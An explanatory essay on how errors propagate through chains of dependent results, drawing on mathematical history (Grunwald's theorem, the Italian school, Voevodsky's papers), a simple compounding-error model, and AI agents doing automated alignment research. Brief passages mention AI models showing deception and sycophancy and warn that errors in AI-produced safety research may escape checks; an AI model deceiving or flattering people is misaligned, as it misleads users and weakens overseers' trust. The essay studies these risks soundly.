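# How errors compound in long chains of AI-assisted research

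## How one mistake spreads through later work

Research builds on earlier research. A mathematician who proves a new theorem relies on many older ones, and an engineer who tests a new AI model relies on tests that other people designed. If one of those theorems or tests is wrong and nobody has noticed, the mistake passes into the work that uses it. Mathematics has some of the best-documented cases, because mathematicians can usually agree eventually on whether a proof works. The problem matters more now that AI systems carry out long stretches of research with little supervision, including research on the safety of AI itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), written with help from more than 100 participants from 13 countries, reports that AI developers already use AI to automate major parts of their internal safety and oversight work.

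### Which results fall

Take five results, A to E, and suppose that B is wrong.

| Result | What its argument uses | What happens if B is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A | nothing else on the list | stands |
| B | nothing else on the list | is wrong |
| C | A and B | loses its support |
| D | C | loses its support |
| E | A | stands |

A dependency graph is a map of which results use which others. C and D are dependent results of B, because C uses B directly and D uses it through C. If B fails, both lose their support, though whoever wrote D may never have read B. The extent of the damage depends on which result contains the mistake. A mistake in D would affect only D, while a mistake in A would also undermine C, D and E.

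C may well be true even though it has lost its support, and someone may find an argument for it that doesn't depend on B. Until then, nobody has a good reason to rely on C.

For most of mathematics, nobody has mapped which results depend on which. *TheoremGraph* (Kurgan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that mathematicians typically cite a whole paper instead of the exact lemma they need (a smaller theorem used to prove a bigger one), partly because they expect expert readers to fill in the rest. The team used software to extract 18.3 million candidate dependencies from 11.7 million statements in online mathematics papers. When a separate AI model checked the links from a sample of 500 papers, it accepted about 68% of them. So when a mistake comes to light, somebody usually has to work out by hand which later results rely on it. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026)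 also describes a "trust bottleneck" in which no researcher can personally verify every result they need, so they tend to rely on people they know and journals they trust.

### True theorems, false theorems and who used them

In November 1994, subscribers to the mailing list of the QED project, an early plan for a computer-checked library of mathematics, argued about how much harm false theorems do to later work. Lyle Burkhead said he had never seen other theorems built on a false one with disastrous results, and doubted that anyone else had. Thomas Forster suspected a selection effect, since people forget false proofs of false statements. David Mumford, a geometer at Harvard, quoted both in *Errors in Mathematics* (1994) and answered with the story of a whole school of geometers that went wrong. He then put the question to a colleague, Barry Mazur, and forwarded the reply to the list.

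*False theorems in print?* (Mumford, 1994) reproduces in full a letter from Mazur. Mazur wrote that isolated false proofs are plentiful, and that the more interesting case is a false theorem that other people have used, leaving "a body of work that must be either rejected or put on hold". He thought mathematicians would find it hard to forget a whole theory that collapsed in this way, which counts against Forster. But he also gave Forster some support when he remarked that mathematicians hardly remember anything, true or false, and so do not notice their ignorance of their predecessors' bad work.

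A faulty proof can belong to a true theorem, a false theorem that nobody used, or a false theorem that others used.

Mazur had several examples of true theorems with faulty proofs, among them Dehn's lemma. Roughly, it states that if a loop in three-dimensional space is the edge of a disk that crosses itself in its interior, the loop is also the edge of a disk that does not cross itself. Max Dehn published a proof in 1910. In 1929 Hellmuth Kneser found a gap, meaning a step that does not follow as written, and Christos Papakyriakopoulos proved the lemma in 1957. In the 28 years between, a careful author could still have used the lemma by writing "if Dehn's lemma holds, then ...", which makes the new theorem a conditional result. Mazur's examples also included a theorem of Solomon Lefschetz about algebraic surfaces. Mumford (1994), in *The Fermat-Wiles Theorem*, recalled a seminar in the 1950s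 that tried to read Lefschetz's prize-winning proof and gave up. By then William Hodge had proved the theorem by completely different methods.

Cases like these may be typical. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, an essay, repeats a remark by Ralph Boas, an editor of *Mathematical Reviews*, that most of the new results in the papers under review were true but perhaps half of the proofs were wrong. The remark is hearsay, reported by Richard Hamming, and the essay acknowledges that its evidence is anecdotal. It also describes how the publishers of David Hilbert's collected papers found so many errors that they hired Olga Taussky-Todd to correct them, which took three years. Every theorem survived without major changes except those in one late paper, a supposed proof of the continuum hypothesis. The essay contrasts this with psychology, where more rigorous repeats of flawed studies typically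 find much smaller effects, or opposite ones. Mathematicians seem to be often right about a theorem even when their proof is wrong, but these examples don't show whether the same is true of AI systems.

Mazur told a story about a false theorem that nobody used. It concerned cubic fourfolds, which are four-dimensional shapes, each defined by a single equation of degree three. Geometers call such a shape rational if ordinary coordinates can describe nearly all of it, with one set of coordinates per point. The mathematician Morin had published a paper claiming that all smooth cubic fourfolds are rational. Mazur and Joe Harris saw at once that the paper had to be wrong, and a student of Harris's found the error. Mazur was struck by a later article in which Gino Fano often quotes Morin's paper. As far as Mazur and Harris could tell, Fano's article is completely correct, because he quoted only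 from the correct portion of Morin's paper. Mazur's partial explanation was that errors often occur in turgid passages, which people skip.

Finding the error in Morin's proof left open whether the claim itself was false. Katzarkov, Kontsevich and colleagues (2025) settled the question in August 2025, when they proved in *Birational Invariants from Hodge Structures and Quantum Multiplication* that the very general cubic fourfold (in effect, one picked at random) is not rational. *Integral Hodge structures and atoms of fourfolds* (2026) describes their method as a new tool for the subject. Guéré (2026) has since given a condition that every rational cubic fourfold must meet, in *On the irrationality of cubic fourfolds*.

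Fano's article depends on a false paper but, through luck or good taste, not on any of its false statements. A dependency graph therefore shows the article as depending on something false only if it maps whole papers rather than individual statements.

In the letter, Mazur gave no firm example of a false theorem that others had used. Some famous errors by Poincaré and Hilbert might qualify, but Mazur left it to historians to find out whether anyone had seriously built on them. Number theory has a clear case. In 1932 Richard Brauer, Helmut Hasse and Emmy Noether published their Main Theorem, which describes a large family of number systems where a times b need not equal b times a. One step relied on an Existence Theorem, which the paper did not prove. It states that there is a larger field of numbers with certain properties at a chosen handful of primes. *The Brauer-Hasse-Noether theorem*,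 a history of the episode, traces the reference printed at that step to a footnote in another of Hasse's papers, where Hasse promised a proof "in another place".

In 1933 Hasse's former student Wilhelm Grunwald supplied a theorem much stronger than the step required. His proof cited a false lemma from his own thesis, where he had not seen that the prime 2 needs separate treatment. Nobody noticed for 15 years, and George Whaples published a second, simpler proof in 1942. In the spring of 1948 Shianghao Wang, who attended Emil Artin's seminar at Princeton, came to Artin's office with a counterexample to a lemma in the proof. An hour or two later Wang had a counterexample to the theorem itself. John Tate, who was in the room, remembered everyone's astonishment that a famous theorem with two published proofs could be wrong.

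The chain ran from the lemma to Grunwald's theorem, then to the Existence Theorem and the Main Theorem, with further results on top. Each result depended on the one before it, so the error in the lemma left all the later ones without a valid proof. The repair turned out to be easy. Grunwald's theorem fails only in some cases where the degree of the larger field is divisible by 8. Hasse soon showed that the weaker Existence Theorem holds in every case, which was all the Main Theorem required. He had been looking for a way around Grunwald's theorem for years because he thought its proof was a poor basis for such a fundamental result.

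### The simplest model

How often should a long chain of work go wrong? The simplest model needs two numbers: the per-step error rate e, which is the chance that a single step is wrong, and the number of steps n. One step is right with probability 1 − e. Two steps in a row are both right with probability (1 − e) × (1 − e). A chain of n steps is therefore clean, from start to finish, with probability

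(1 − e)^n

If each step in a chain has an independent 1% chance of error, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Half of all chains will have failed by about step 69. If checks catch and fix 90% of errors before anyone uses them, the effective error rate drops to 0.1%, and the chance of completing 100 steps without an uncorrected error rises to about 90%.

| Steps | Clean chains at 1% error per step | With checks that fix 90% of errors |
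|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 69 | 50% | 93% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

The risk depends roughly on e multiplied by n. Checks of this quality let a chain grow ten times as long at the same risk, so 1,000 steps with checks are as risky as 100 without them. In a dependency graph, n counts a result and everything it rests on. In the example, D rests on A, B and C, so its n is 4.

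Boas's remark is a good test of the formula. If half of all proofs are wrong, a chain of ten results contains no errors only about one time in a thousand. Mathematics would be unreliable by now, and it plainly isn't, so at least one assumption must be badly off.

The formula assumes that every step has the same error rate, that errors are independent, that any error ruins the end result, and that nobody repairs anything later. The last two assumptions failed in the Grunwald episode, since the Main Theorem survived and Hasse repaired the argument beneath it. The episode also casts some doubt on independence, because a second published proof did not expose the mistake in the first. Correlated errors, which tend to occur together because their sources share assumptions, data or training, are a bigger worry when the author and the checker are similar AI models. Researchers have used long tasks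 with known answers to measure whether an AI model's error rate stays constant. The cases from mathematics and AI research test all four assumptions. Later repair makes the formula overestimate the risk of a wrong end result, while an error rate that rises as the work goes on makes it underestimate that risk.

### Proof assistants, agents and alignment research

A proof assistant is software in which people or AI systems write a proof so that a computer can check every step. Lean is the most widely used among mathematicians, and Coq and Isabelle are others. Rewriting a definition, statement or proof in the language of such a program is called formalization. Big programs like Lean have bugs, so its designers isolated the checking in a small core called the kernel. Other parts of Lean may search for a proof or fill in details, and the kernel accepts or rejects the fully spelled-out result.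 The Lean guide *What is the kernel?* explains that users therefore don't have to trust the code behind the other features.

A proof in Lean must name everything it uses, so Lean proofs already contain their dependency graph. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) extracted this graph for Lean's main library and counted 308,129 declarations (mostly definitions and theorems) with 8.4 million links between them. Lean itself filled in 74.2% of the links, which do not appear in the text people wrote.

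Lean has two limits that matter for long chains. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, check marks appear beside a finished theorem even if an earlier theorem it uses still has a hole in its proof, and a user has to run a separate command to find out. Lean also can't establish that the formal statement it has checked matches the informal theorem its author intended, a property called statement fidelity.

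An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools and its own earlier output. The model writes a command, for example to run a program or search the web. Ordinary software carries out the command and adds the result to the text the model reads before choosing its next command. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* also defines agents as doing this with little to no human oversight. The full record of one run, called a trajectory, is a chain in the sense of the formula, but a wrong answer at step 12 becomes part of what the model reads at step 13.

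Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents do some of this research. The agents proposed training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods reduced the failures significantly, and they also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had experimented on. Public benchmarks already measured these failures, so the agents had a score to improve.

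*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that researchers cannot measure the alignment of a sufficiently advanced AI directly and have to study proxies instead. A proof assistant's kernel rejects invalid steps in a formal proof, but an experiment on a badly chosen proxy can run smoothly and produce a plausible number, which later work then takes as given. The paper predicts that errors in AI-produced alignment research will be harder to identify than errors in human research, even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone.

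## The Italian school of algebraic geometry

The geometers in Mumford's 1994 reply to the QED list were the Italian school of algebraic geometry, which led the study of algebraic surfaces from about 1885 to 1935. Gino Fano, the careful reader in Mazur's letter, was one of them. Most of the school's famous theorems are true, but its members also published false ones with proofs in much the same style. By the 1940s, mathematicians elsewhere had begun to doubt the foundations of the whole theory.

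### Surfaces, and three people who studied them

An algebraic curve is the set of solutions of a polynomial equation such as x² + y² = 1. An algebraic surface has one more dimension, like the sphere x² + y² + z² = 1. Geometers usually let the coordinates be complex numbers, which have two parts each, so a curve has two dimensions and a surface has four. The curve then looks like a sphere, a doughnut, or a doughnut with more holes, and the number of holes is called its genus. The surface is much harder to picture. By about 1870 mathematicians had a good theory of curves, and *The Historical Development of Algebraic Geometry* (Dieudonné, 2018) explains that the Italians wanted to do the same for surfaces and higher dimensions.

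Guido Castelnuovo (1865–1952) and Federigo Enriques (1871–1946) did much of the early work together. Castelnuovo married Enriques's sister in 1896, according to MacTutor's *Abramo Giulio Umberto Federigo Enriques*. Their greatest achievement as collaborators was to sort all algebraic surfaces into a few large classes. Francesco Severi (1879–1961) rose quickly and won a medal at the 1908 International Congress of Mathematicians in Rome. IMPA's *Francesco Severi (1879-1961)* lists Henri Poincaré among the jury.

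### What the theorem states

Surfaces have two natural versions of the genus. Alfred Clebsch introduced the geometric genus, p_g, in 1868. A year later Arthur Cayley found a formula for a second number, the arithmetic genus p_a, which is easier to calculate. The two agreed on the first surfaces tried, but in 1871 Cayley noticed that they differ on some surfaces made of straight lines. Their difference, q = p_g − p_a, came to be called the irregularity (Kleiman 2014, *The Picard Scheme*).

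The irregularity q is related to how curves can move on the surface. In the simplest families, called linear systems, each curve's equation is a mix of the same few equations in different proportions. Castelnuovo and Enriques proved in the 1890s that if q is 0, every continuous family of curves lies inside a linear system. If q is larger, the Italians expected a suitable curve to move in exactly q independent ways beyond those in its linear system.

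To prove this, they studied what happens when one curve in a continuous family approaches another. As a curve D approaches a neighboring curve C, the points where they cross settle into a limiting set of points on C, which depends on the direction D comes from. Together, these limiting sets form the characteristic linear system. It lies inside a possibly larger collection of sets of points on C, called the complete linear system. The disputed theorem, the completeness of the characteristic linear system, is that the two are equal for suitable families. In effect, C can keep moving in any direction in which it can begin to move.

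The count of q extra motions then follows. Suppose the whole family has R dimensions, and the largest linear system in it that contains C has r. The characteristic system has dimension R − 1. For suitable curves, Castelnuovo's earlier work gives the complete system the dimension r − 1 + q. If the two systems are equal, then

R = r + q

In 1905 Castelnuovo used this equation, which he considered proved, to construct a space called the Picard variety. Each of its points represents one linear system in the continuous family, so the variety has q dimensions. He deduced what Kleiman calls the Fundamental Theorem of Irregular Surfaces, which equates four numbers, two defined in geometry, one in calculus and one in topology. That theorem depended on completeness.

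### The missing step

Enriques published his proof of completeness in December 1904. He showed that for every set of points in the complete system there is a curve "infinitely close" to C that meets C in exactly those points. Mumford (2011), in *Intuition and Rigor and Enriques's Quest*, checked this step and found it correct. Enriques then assumed without proof that an infinitely close curve is the beginning of an actual motion of C.

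A small movement that satisfies an equation to a first approximation may not correspond to any movement that satisfies it exactly. For example, the solutions of y² = 0 in the plane are the points of the x-axis. If one of these points moves off the axis by a tiny amount ε, y² becomes ε², which is negligible compared with ε, so the equation still holds to a first approximation. Yet no point off the axis satisfies it exactly. Enriques had to rule out this possibility for curves on a surface, but he didn't.

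Severi's 1905 proof relied on the same assumption. *Recalcitrant Disagreement in Mathematics* (De Toffoli and Fontanari, 2023) reports that the school accepted both proofs for about fifteen years, until Severi himself pointed out the gap in 1921.

By then Poincaré's papers of 1910 and 1911 had proved what the theory needed. He sliced the surface into a family of curves, used integrals to pick out a set of points on each slice, and let those points sweep out a new curve as the slice moved. This gave him a family with r = 0 and R = q. In 1921 Severi used this construction to prove a restricted version of completeness, which was enough for Castelnuovo's theorem. So Castelnuovo's theorem had no valid support from 1905 to 1910, and the work needed to repair it was in print more than ten years before anyone noticed the error. As with Grunwald's theorem, the result that depended on the faulty theorem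 needed only a weaker version of it.

The theory was therefore safe, but the Italians were unhappy that Poincaré had used calculus to prove a purely algebraic statement, and they wanted a proof in their own terms. The argument from 1921 to 1949 was about whether anyone had found one.

| Year | Author | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1904 | Enriques | gap: assumes that an infinitely close curve starts a real motion |
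| 1905 | Severi | the same gap |
| 1910–11 | Poincaré | correct, but uses calculus |
| 1936 | Enriques | good ideas, but no definition of the objects involved |
| 1938 | Beniamino Segre | beyond repair |
| 1942 | Enriques | good ideas, still not rigorous |
| 1942 | Severi | serious error |
| 1958 | Severi | relies on an unproved principle |
| 1961 | Grothendieck | correct and purely algebraic |

In his 1936 paper, Enriques tried to fill the gap with an approach he called *pienamente rigorosa* (fully rigorous). He argued that if the curve can move by one infinitely small step, it should be able to repeat that step, and the steps should add up to a real motion. He then gave a second argument that, like Poincaré's, sliced the surface into curves. It required infinitely close sets of points to sweep out infinitely close curves, but Enriques never explained what that meant, which Mumford calls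 a major gap.

The quarrel was at its worst in 1942, when Enriques and Severi published rival proofs in the same Swiss journal and Severi criticized Enriques's. Both proofs were wrong. Severi found a radical error in his own while lecturing on it, and by 1944 he had conceded that he had made no progress on the question since 1921. "I really wish that this thing could be settled," Enriques wrote to Segre in 1945. He said that his own proof was also erroneous, and that finding the mistake had shown him the one in Severi's. He complained that Severi had been able to add a note, while he had not been able to add anything to his own paper.

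Enriques died the next year. In lecture notes from 1947, Severi announced that he had an algebraic proof for a certain class of curves, 43 years after he first stated the theorem. De Toffoli and Fontanari suspect that this proof was the argument in his 1958 treatise, where Severi admitted that he needed a principle he had established only under an extra hypothesis. He wrote that it seemed natural to suppose the principle was always true.

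Castelnuovo was more candid. *Two Letters by Guido Castelnuovo* (Ciliberto and Fontanari, 2022) translates a letter of November 1947 in which he urged Severi to help fill "that gap we all perceive". In his preface to Enriques's last book, which he brought out in 1949, Castelnuovo wrote that all the algebraic attempts had failed and that he could not see how to make Enriques's latest suggestion rigorous.

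### Two false claims

Completeness was at least true. Severi also published claims that were false, and two of them have clear refutations.

In 1934 Severi claimed that the classes of rationally equivalent cycles on a surface form a finite-dimensional space. In the simplest case, a cycle is a finite collection of points, and two collections are rationally equivalent if one can turn into the other along a family whose parameter is a point on a line. On a curve, the classes of collections of a given size do form a finite-dimensional space, whose dimension is the genus. In 1968 Mumford proved that Severi's claim is false for every surface with a positive geometric genus. Many surfaces meet this condition, including all smooth ones defined in three-dimensional space by a single equation of degree 4 or more.

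In 1946 Severi claimed to prove that a surface of degree 6 in three-dimensional space has at most 52 nodes. A node is a point where the surface looks like two cones meeting at their tips. Wolf Barth published a surface of degree 6 with 65 nodes in 1996, and a year later David Jaffe and Daniel Ruberman proved that 65 is the maximum.

A reader in 1950 who wanted to use one of these results had little basis for judging whether it was correct. Severi had presented all of them as theorems with proofs, and he was one of the most decorated geometers alive.

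### Finding the wrong step

The philosopher Kenny Easwaran suggested in 2015 that mathematicians hold published proofs to an unwritten rule, the convertibility norm. De Toffoli and Fontanari quote Easwaran's formulation, in which "any counterexample can reveal the incorrect step". If somebody finds an object for which a proof's conclusion is false, a critic can check whether each step holds for that object, and at least one must fail. This works only if the author wrote the steps down in enough detail to test. Once critics find the failed step, they know what to repair and often which weaker theorem they can keep.

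Mathematicians dealt quickly with the mistake in Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-color theorem once they had found it. In 1879 Kempe published an argument that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring countries always differ, and other mathematicians accepted it. In 1890 Percy Heawood pointed out that Kempe had overlooked certain arrangements of countries. Heawood had no counterexample to the theorem, which is true (Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer). But Kempe's argument was explicit enough for Heawood to find the exact place where it failed, and nobody defended it afterward.

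Italian geometers found faulty steps in the school's proofs, as Severi did in 1921 and Enriques in the 1940s, and De Toffoli and Fontanari note that disagreements about any single proof were short. But new faulty proofs kept replacing old ones, and the school accepted several of them at different times. De Toffoli and Fontanari conclude that the school had come to accept proofs that were not rigorous.

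They also distinguish errors from gaps. An error is a definite false statement, and pointing it out usually ends the argument. Every published proof leaves something out, though, so people can disagree for a long time about whether a gap is too big. They suggest that disagreement over large gaps can violate the convertibility norm, because the critic has nothing definite to point to.

Enriques's argument of 1936 shows how far this can go. He reasoned about infinitely close curves without defining them, so nobody could check whether his steps were true of such curves. Enriques thought the argument fully rigorous. Castelnuovo, who knew his work better than almost anyone, read the version in the last book and could not see how to make it into a proof. Mumford concluded in 2011 that it was nearly complete. If these three came to such different verdicts, an outsider had very little chance of sorting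 the school's results into true and false by reading the proofs. (Detail alone may not be enough either. Carlos Simpson's counterexample to a much later paper by Vladimir Voevodsky also failed to show anyone which step was wrong.)

Severi's position made things worse. He was the only mathematician in the Accademia d'Italia, and from 1939 he was president for life of the national institute for advanced mathematics, which he had founded. De Toffoli and Fontanari argue that these positions allowed him to keep publishing and teaching doubtful results, which they call an abuse of authority that can block a field's normal checks on itself. They see his main failing as not separating what he had proved from what he was guessing.

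### New foundations

Mathematicians outside the school eventually stopped trying to repair its proofs one by one and rebuilt the subject's foundations. In a mid-1930s survey of the theory of surfaces, Oscar Zariski, who had studied with Castelnuovo in Rome, re-examined the proofs of 1904 and 1905 to identify the assumption they relied on. He then helped introduce the algebra the subject had lacked.

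In 1941 André Weil sketched a proof of a version of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. Its key ingredient was a theorem of Castelnuovo's that Weil had found in a textbook by Severi. The Italians had worked with complex numbers, but Weil needed their theory for finite number systems, so he had to redo the foundations of algebraic geometry to supply the details. The first part of that work appeared in 1946, and the full proof in 1948.

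Alexander Grothendieck gave Enriques's infinitely close curves a precise meaning in the theory of schemes. He did this by allowing functions that are not zero but become zero when squared or raised to some higher power. In the example y² = 0, y is such a function, and it records an infinitely small first step that does not extend to a real motion. Pierre Cartier had proved that if the underlying numbers behave like the complex numbers, such functions cannot occur on a space that is also a group, with points that can be added and subtracted. The Picard variety is such a group, so an infinitely small first step there always extends to a real motion, as Enriques had assumed in 1904.

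Grothendieck announced the proof in February 1961. Mumford gave a full account in a 1964 course at Harvard, which he published in 1966 as *Lectures on Curves on an Algebraic Surface*. In the book, he described the Italian dispute as "an endless and depressing controversy" that had obscured the lack of any algebraic proof.

The new foundations also explained why the theorem had been so hard to prove. The theorem can fail in number systems where some prime p counts as zero, as 12 does on a clock face. In 1955 Jun-ichi Igusa found an example in which q is 2 but the Picard variety has only one dimension. Any proof that would work equally well in those systems must therefore contain a mistake. Enriques had no way of knowing this, but his idea of repeating a small step is not ruled out, because it does not work in those systems. When Mumford wrote it out in modern language, it required dividing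 by the whole numbers up to n, which is impossible if one of them counts as zero.

The repair was slow, and an algebraic proof of completeness came only 56 years after Enriques first claimed one. Kleiman counts more than twenty mathematicians who worked on the algebraic theory of the Picard variety over nearly fifteen years before Grothendieck settled its main questions. Some of this work extended the theory, and the rebuilt version covers many number systems that the Italians had never considered.

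### Did the school collapse?

Much of the Italian school's work survived, contrary to the popular story that the school collapsed because its theorems were wrong. Its classification of surfaces was essentially right, and Kunihiko Kodaira and Igor Shafarevich's school later proved it again by modern methods. *Objectivity and Rigor in Classical Italian Algebraic Geometry* (De Toffoli and Fontanari) calls the classification a historic breakthrough. Severi's early work also survived. Between 1905 and 1910 he proved basic facts about how many essentially different curves a surface can contain, and *The Picard scheme* (Kleiman 2005) records that André Néron and Teruhisa Matsusaka extended them to other number systems in the 1950s. Mumford had once assumed that the Italians were hopelessly stuck on completeness, but by 2011 he was calling Enriques a visionary whose intuitions "never seemed to fail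 him", unlike Severi's.

Several historians also defend the school's standards, at least in its early decades. *Hommage à Federigo Enriques*, a tribute by the Belgian geometer Lucien Godeaux, describes how Castelnuovo subjected the questions behind the theory of surfaces to severe criticism as it took shape. Godeaux also reports that in 1901 Corrado Segre, another leading Italian, noticed that a well-known proof by the German geometer Max Noether did not cover every case. In 1889 Castelnuovo had used an unproved principle, but he said so in a footnote, so readers could see that his result depended on it. He thought such attempts were useful as long as the author states openly "what is admitted and what is proven".

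Ciro Ciliberto and Emma Sallent Del Colombo, whom De Toffoli and Fontanari quote, find Severi's papers from before the First World War careful and rigorous, but describe some of his later theories as having "collapsed as houses of cards" under criticism. At the International Congress in Amsterdam in 1954, Weil and Pierre Samuel interrupted Severi so often that he could not finish his talk.

Errors can't fully explain the school's decline. De Toffoli and Fontanari place its peak before the First World War and the first signs of decline in the 1920s, well before Severi's false claims of 1934 and 1946. Nastasi and Rogora (2020), in *From internationalization to autarky*, blame much of the decline on politics. Castelnuovo, Enriques and others had promoted an international outlook in Rome, but between the wars a short-sighted, inward-looking one replaced it, represented mainly by Severi. The racial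 laws of 1938 then drove Jewish mathematicians, including Enriques, out of the universities. An isolated school with one dominant figure had fewer people who could tell him he was wrong, so the politics and the errors probably made each other worse.

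## Voevodsky's two mistaken papers

Grothendieck's foundations gave algebraic geometers exact definitions, but people still had to check long proofs by reading them. Vladimir Voevodsky, a mathematician at the Institute for Advanced Study, won the Fields Medal in 2002 for his work in algebraic geometry. Two of his papers contained serious mistakes, and for fifteen years he didn't believe that one of the mistakes was real. In a public lecture, *Univalent Foundations*, Voevodsky (2014) explained how both mistakes had lasted so long.

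### Bloch's Lemma 1.1

Voevodsky's story starts with a mistake by another mathematician, Spencer Bloch. In the 1980s geometers hoped for a theory called motivic cohomology, which would attach a family of groups (sets with a reversible way of combining elements) to every shape defined by polynomial equations. In 1986 Bloch published a candidate, the higher Chow groups, which he wanted to use to break another important family of groups, algebraic K-theory, into simpler pieces.

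Soon afterward Andrei Suslin found a mistake in the proof of Lemma 1.1. Levine (1994), in *Bloch's higher Chow groups revisited*, explains that this left Bloch without a proof of the localization theorem, which relates the groups of a shape to those of an open part and of the remainder. Bloch also could no longer justify computing the groups of a shape from overlapping pieces, and his link with K-theory needed both results. By Voevodsky's account, the mistake left almost all of the claims in Bloch's paper unsupported.

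Bloch's new proof became public only in 1993. It replaced one paragraph with 30 pages of complex arguments, and other mathematicians took many more years to accept it. Meanwhile, Levine proved several of the results by a different method, but only for a simplified version of the groups that ignores any element that gives zero when added to itself enough times.

The repair used an older result by Mark Spivakovsky. At about the same time, Spivakovsky announced a proof of a famous conjecture, resolution of singularities. Mathematicians believed the proof for several years before someone found a mistake in it. The conjecture was still open when Voevodsky gave his lecture.

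### The lemma in "Cohomological Theory"

Suslin, Eric Friedlander and Voevodsky found an approach to motivic cohomology that avoided Bloch's lemma. It relied instead on "Cohomological Theory of Presheaves with Transfers", which Voevodsky wrote in 1992–93. The paper is about rules that assign a group to every smooth shape, especially rules that assign the same group to a shape and to its product with a line. Its main theorem is, roughly, that rules of a certain kind keep this property after being adjusted so that local information fits together.

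From 1993, several groups of mathematicians studied the paper in seminars and used it in their own work, and none of them noticed a mistake. In 1999–2000, Voevodsky gave a series of lectures at the Institute while Pierre Deligne, another Fields medalist, took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that the proof of a key lemma contained a mistake and that the lemma as stated could not be repaired.

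Voevodsky proved a weaker and more complicated lemma, which was enough for every application. As with Grunwald's theorem, the dependent results did not need the full strength of the false statement. The corrected argument appeared in 2006, probably in *Lecture Notes on Motivic Cohomology* (Mazza, Voevodsky and Weibel, 2006), a book based on the same lectures. The main theorem of the old paper is Theorem 13.8 there, and its proof takes up the last four of the 24 lectures. The book includes a dependency graph of its lectures. It also proves that Voevodsky's groups agree with Bloch's for smooth shapes over many number systems, so the two approaches led to the same theory, although each had a faulty lemma in its history.

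Voevodsky was alarmed that so many readers had missed the mistake. He thought this happened because a technical argument "is hardly ever checked in detail" if it comes from a trusted author, is hard to check and looks like arguments known to be correct.

A simple calculation supports Voevodsky's explanation. Suppose five seminars had read the paper, each with an independent, even chance of catching the mistake. All five would have missed it only one time in 32. Either each seminar's chance was much lower than even, or they missed the mistake for the same reason, which would make their errors correlated. His explanation suggests both. More seminars of the same kind would then have added little. The mistake could be found by one reader who took nothing on trust.

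Nautilus counts two errors in about 60 papers by Voevodsky and calls this "not a bad margin". It isn't bad for one author, but at that rate a chain of 20 papers has only about an even chance of containing no error. The true rate may be higher, since the count includes only the errors that somebody found.

### What Kapranov and Voevodsky claimed

The other paper was older, and its main theorem was false. Voevodsky wrote it with Mikhail Kapranov when both were in Moscow. Sources disagree about the date because there were two versions. *∞-Groupoids as a model for a homotopy category* (Voevodskii and Kapranov, 1990) announced the result in two pages. The full version, *∞-groupoids and homotopy types* (Kapranov and Voevodsky, 1991), appeared in a French journal. In his lecture Voevodsky dated the paper to 1989, perhaps thinking of a conference in Bangor that year, which his online publication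 list mentions beside the paper.

The theorem was about homotopy types. The homotopy type of a space is the part of its shape that stretching, bending and shrinking do not change. A solid ball has the same homotopy type as a single point, but the hollow surface of a ball does not. In 1983 Alexander Grothendieck proposed describing homotopy types algebraically. The description consists of the points of a space, the paths between points, the deformations of one path into another, the deformations between those deformations, and so on without end, along with rules for combining them. Mathematicians call this structure an ∞-groupoid.

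The difficulty is in the rules for combining paths. To combine two paths, one normally follows the first for half the time and the second for the other half. With three paths a, b and c, joining a to b first and then adding c gives c half of the total time. Joining b to c first gives c only a quarter. The two results are different paths, though it is easy to deform one into the other. Grothendieck therefore expected the rules to hold only up to deformation, which makes the structure weak, whereas in a strict structure the rules hold exactly. Weak structures are hard to handle because the deformations must obey rules of their own, which again hold only up to deformation.

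Kapranov and Voevodsky got around the timing problem with a well-known trick. They gave each path its own length, so that lengths add up when paths are combined. They knew that a completely strict structure could not describe every homotopy type, because Ronald Brown and Philip Higgins had proved it. So they let undoing a path or deformation work only up to a further deformation, but kept the rules for combining them exact. They claimed that the resulting ∞-groupoids describe every homotopy type. *Semi-strictification of (∞, n)-categories* (2025) points out that if this claim had been right, there would have been little reason to study weak structures.

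### Simpson's counterexample

In October 1998 Carlos Simpson, a mathematician in Toulouse, posted *Homotopy types of strict 3-groupoids*, which contradicted the theorem. Its counterexample is the ordinary sphere, the surface of a ball.

Pick a point on the sphere and consider the path that never leaves it. Let a and b be two deformations that begin and end with this motionless path. For example, each might open the path into a loop, sweep the loop over the whole sphere and shrink it back to the point. One can carry out a and b one after the other, written a ∘ b, or side by side, written a · b. In a strict structure, the two ways of combining deformations obey an exact rule:

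(a · b) ∘ (c · d) = (a ∘ c) · (b ∘ d)

Now let e be the deformation in which nothing moves. Combining anything with e leaves it unchanged, so one can insert e in two different ways:

a ∘ b = (a · e) ∘ (e · b) = (a ∘ e) · (e ∘ b) = a · b

a ∘ b = (e · a) ∘ (b · e) = (e ∘ b) · (a ∘ e) = b · a

It follows that a · b and b · a are exactly equal. On a sphere they differ, and turning one into the other requires sliding a past b. There are two ways to do this, like passing someone on the left or the right, and on the sphere neither way can be deformed into the other. A strict structure cannot describe the sphere because it treats a · b and b · a as the same from the start, which leaves no way to record the difference between the two ways.

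Much of this was familiar to experts, as Simpson acknowledged. Clemens Berger had already shown that strict structures cannot represent the sphere under the standard method of turning them into spaces. Kapranov and Voevodsky had used an unusual method, to which Berger's result might not have applied. Simpson's proof covers every reasonable method, including theirs.

### Fifteen years without a faulty step

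Simpson could not say where Kapranov and Voevodsky had gone wrong. The two had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it did not apply to their paper. Voevodsky was sure they were right until the fall of 2013, and in his lecture he called the situation outrageous.

He blamed the authors' reputations and a failure of the convertibility norm like the one among the Italians. Simpson had not identified a faulty step, so nobody could tell whether the mistake was in the theorem or in the counterexample. Other mathematicians began to doubt the theorem and stopped using it, but nobody confronted the authors, who were both well known by 1998.

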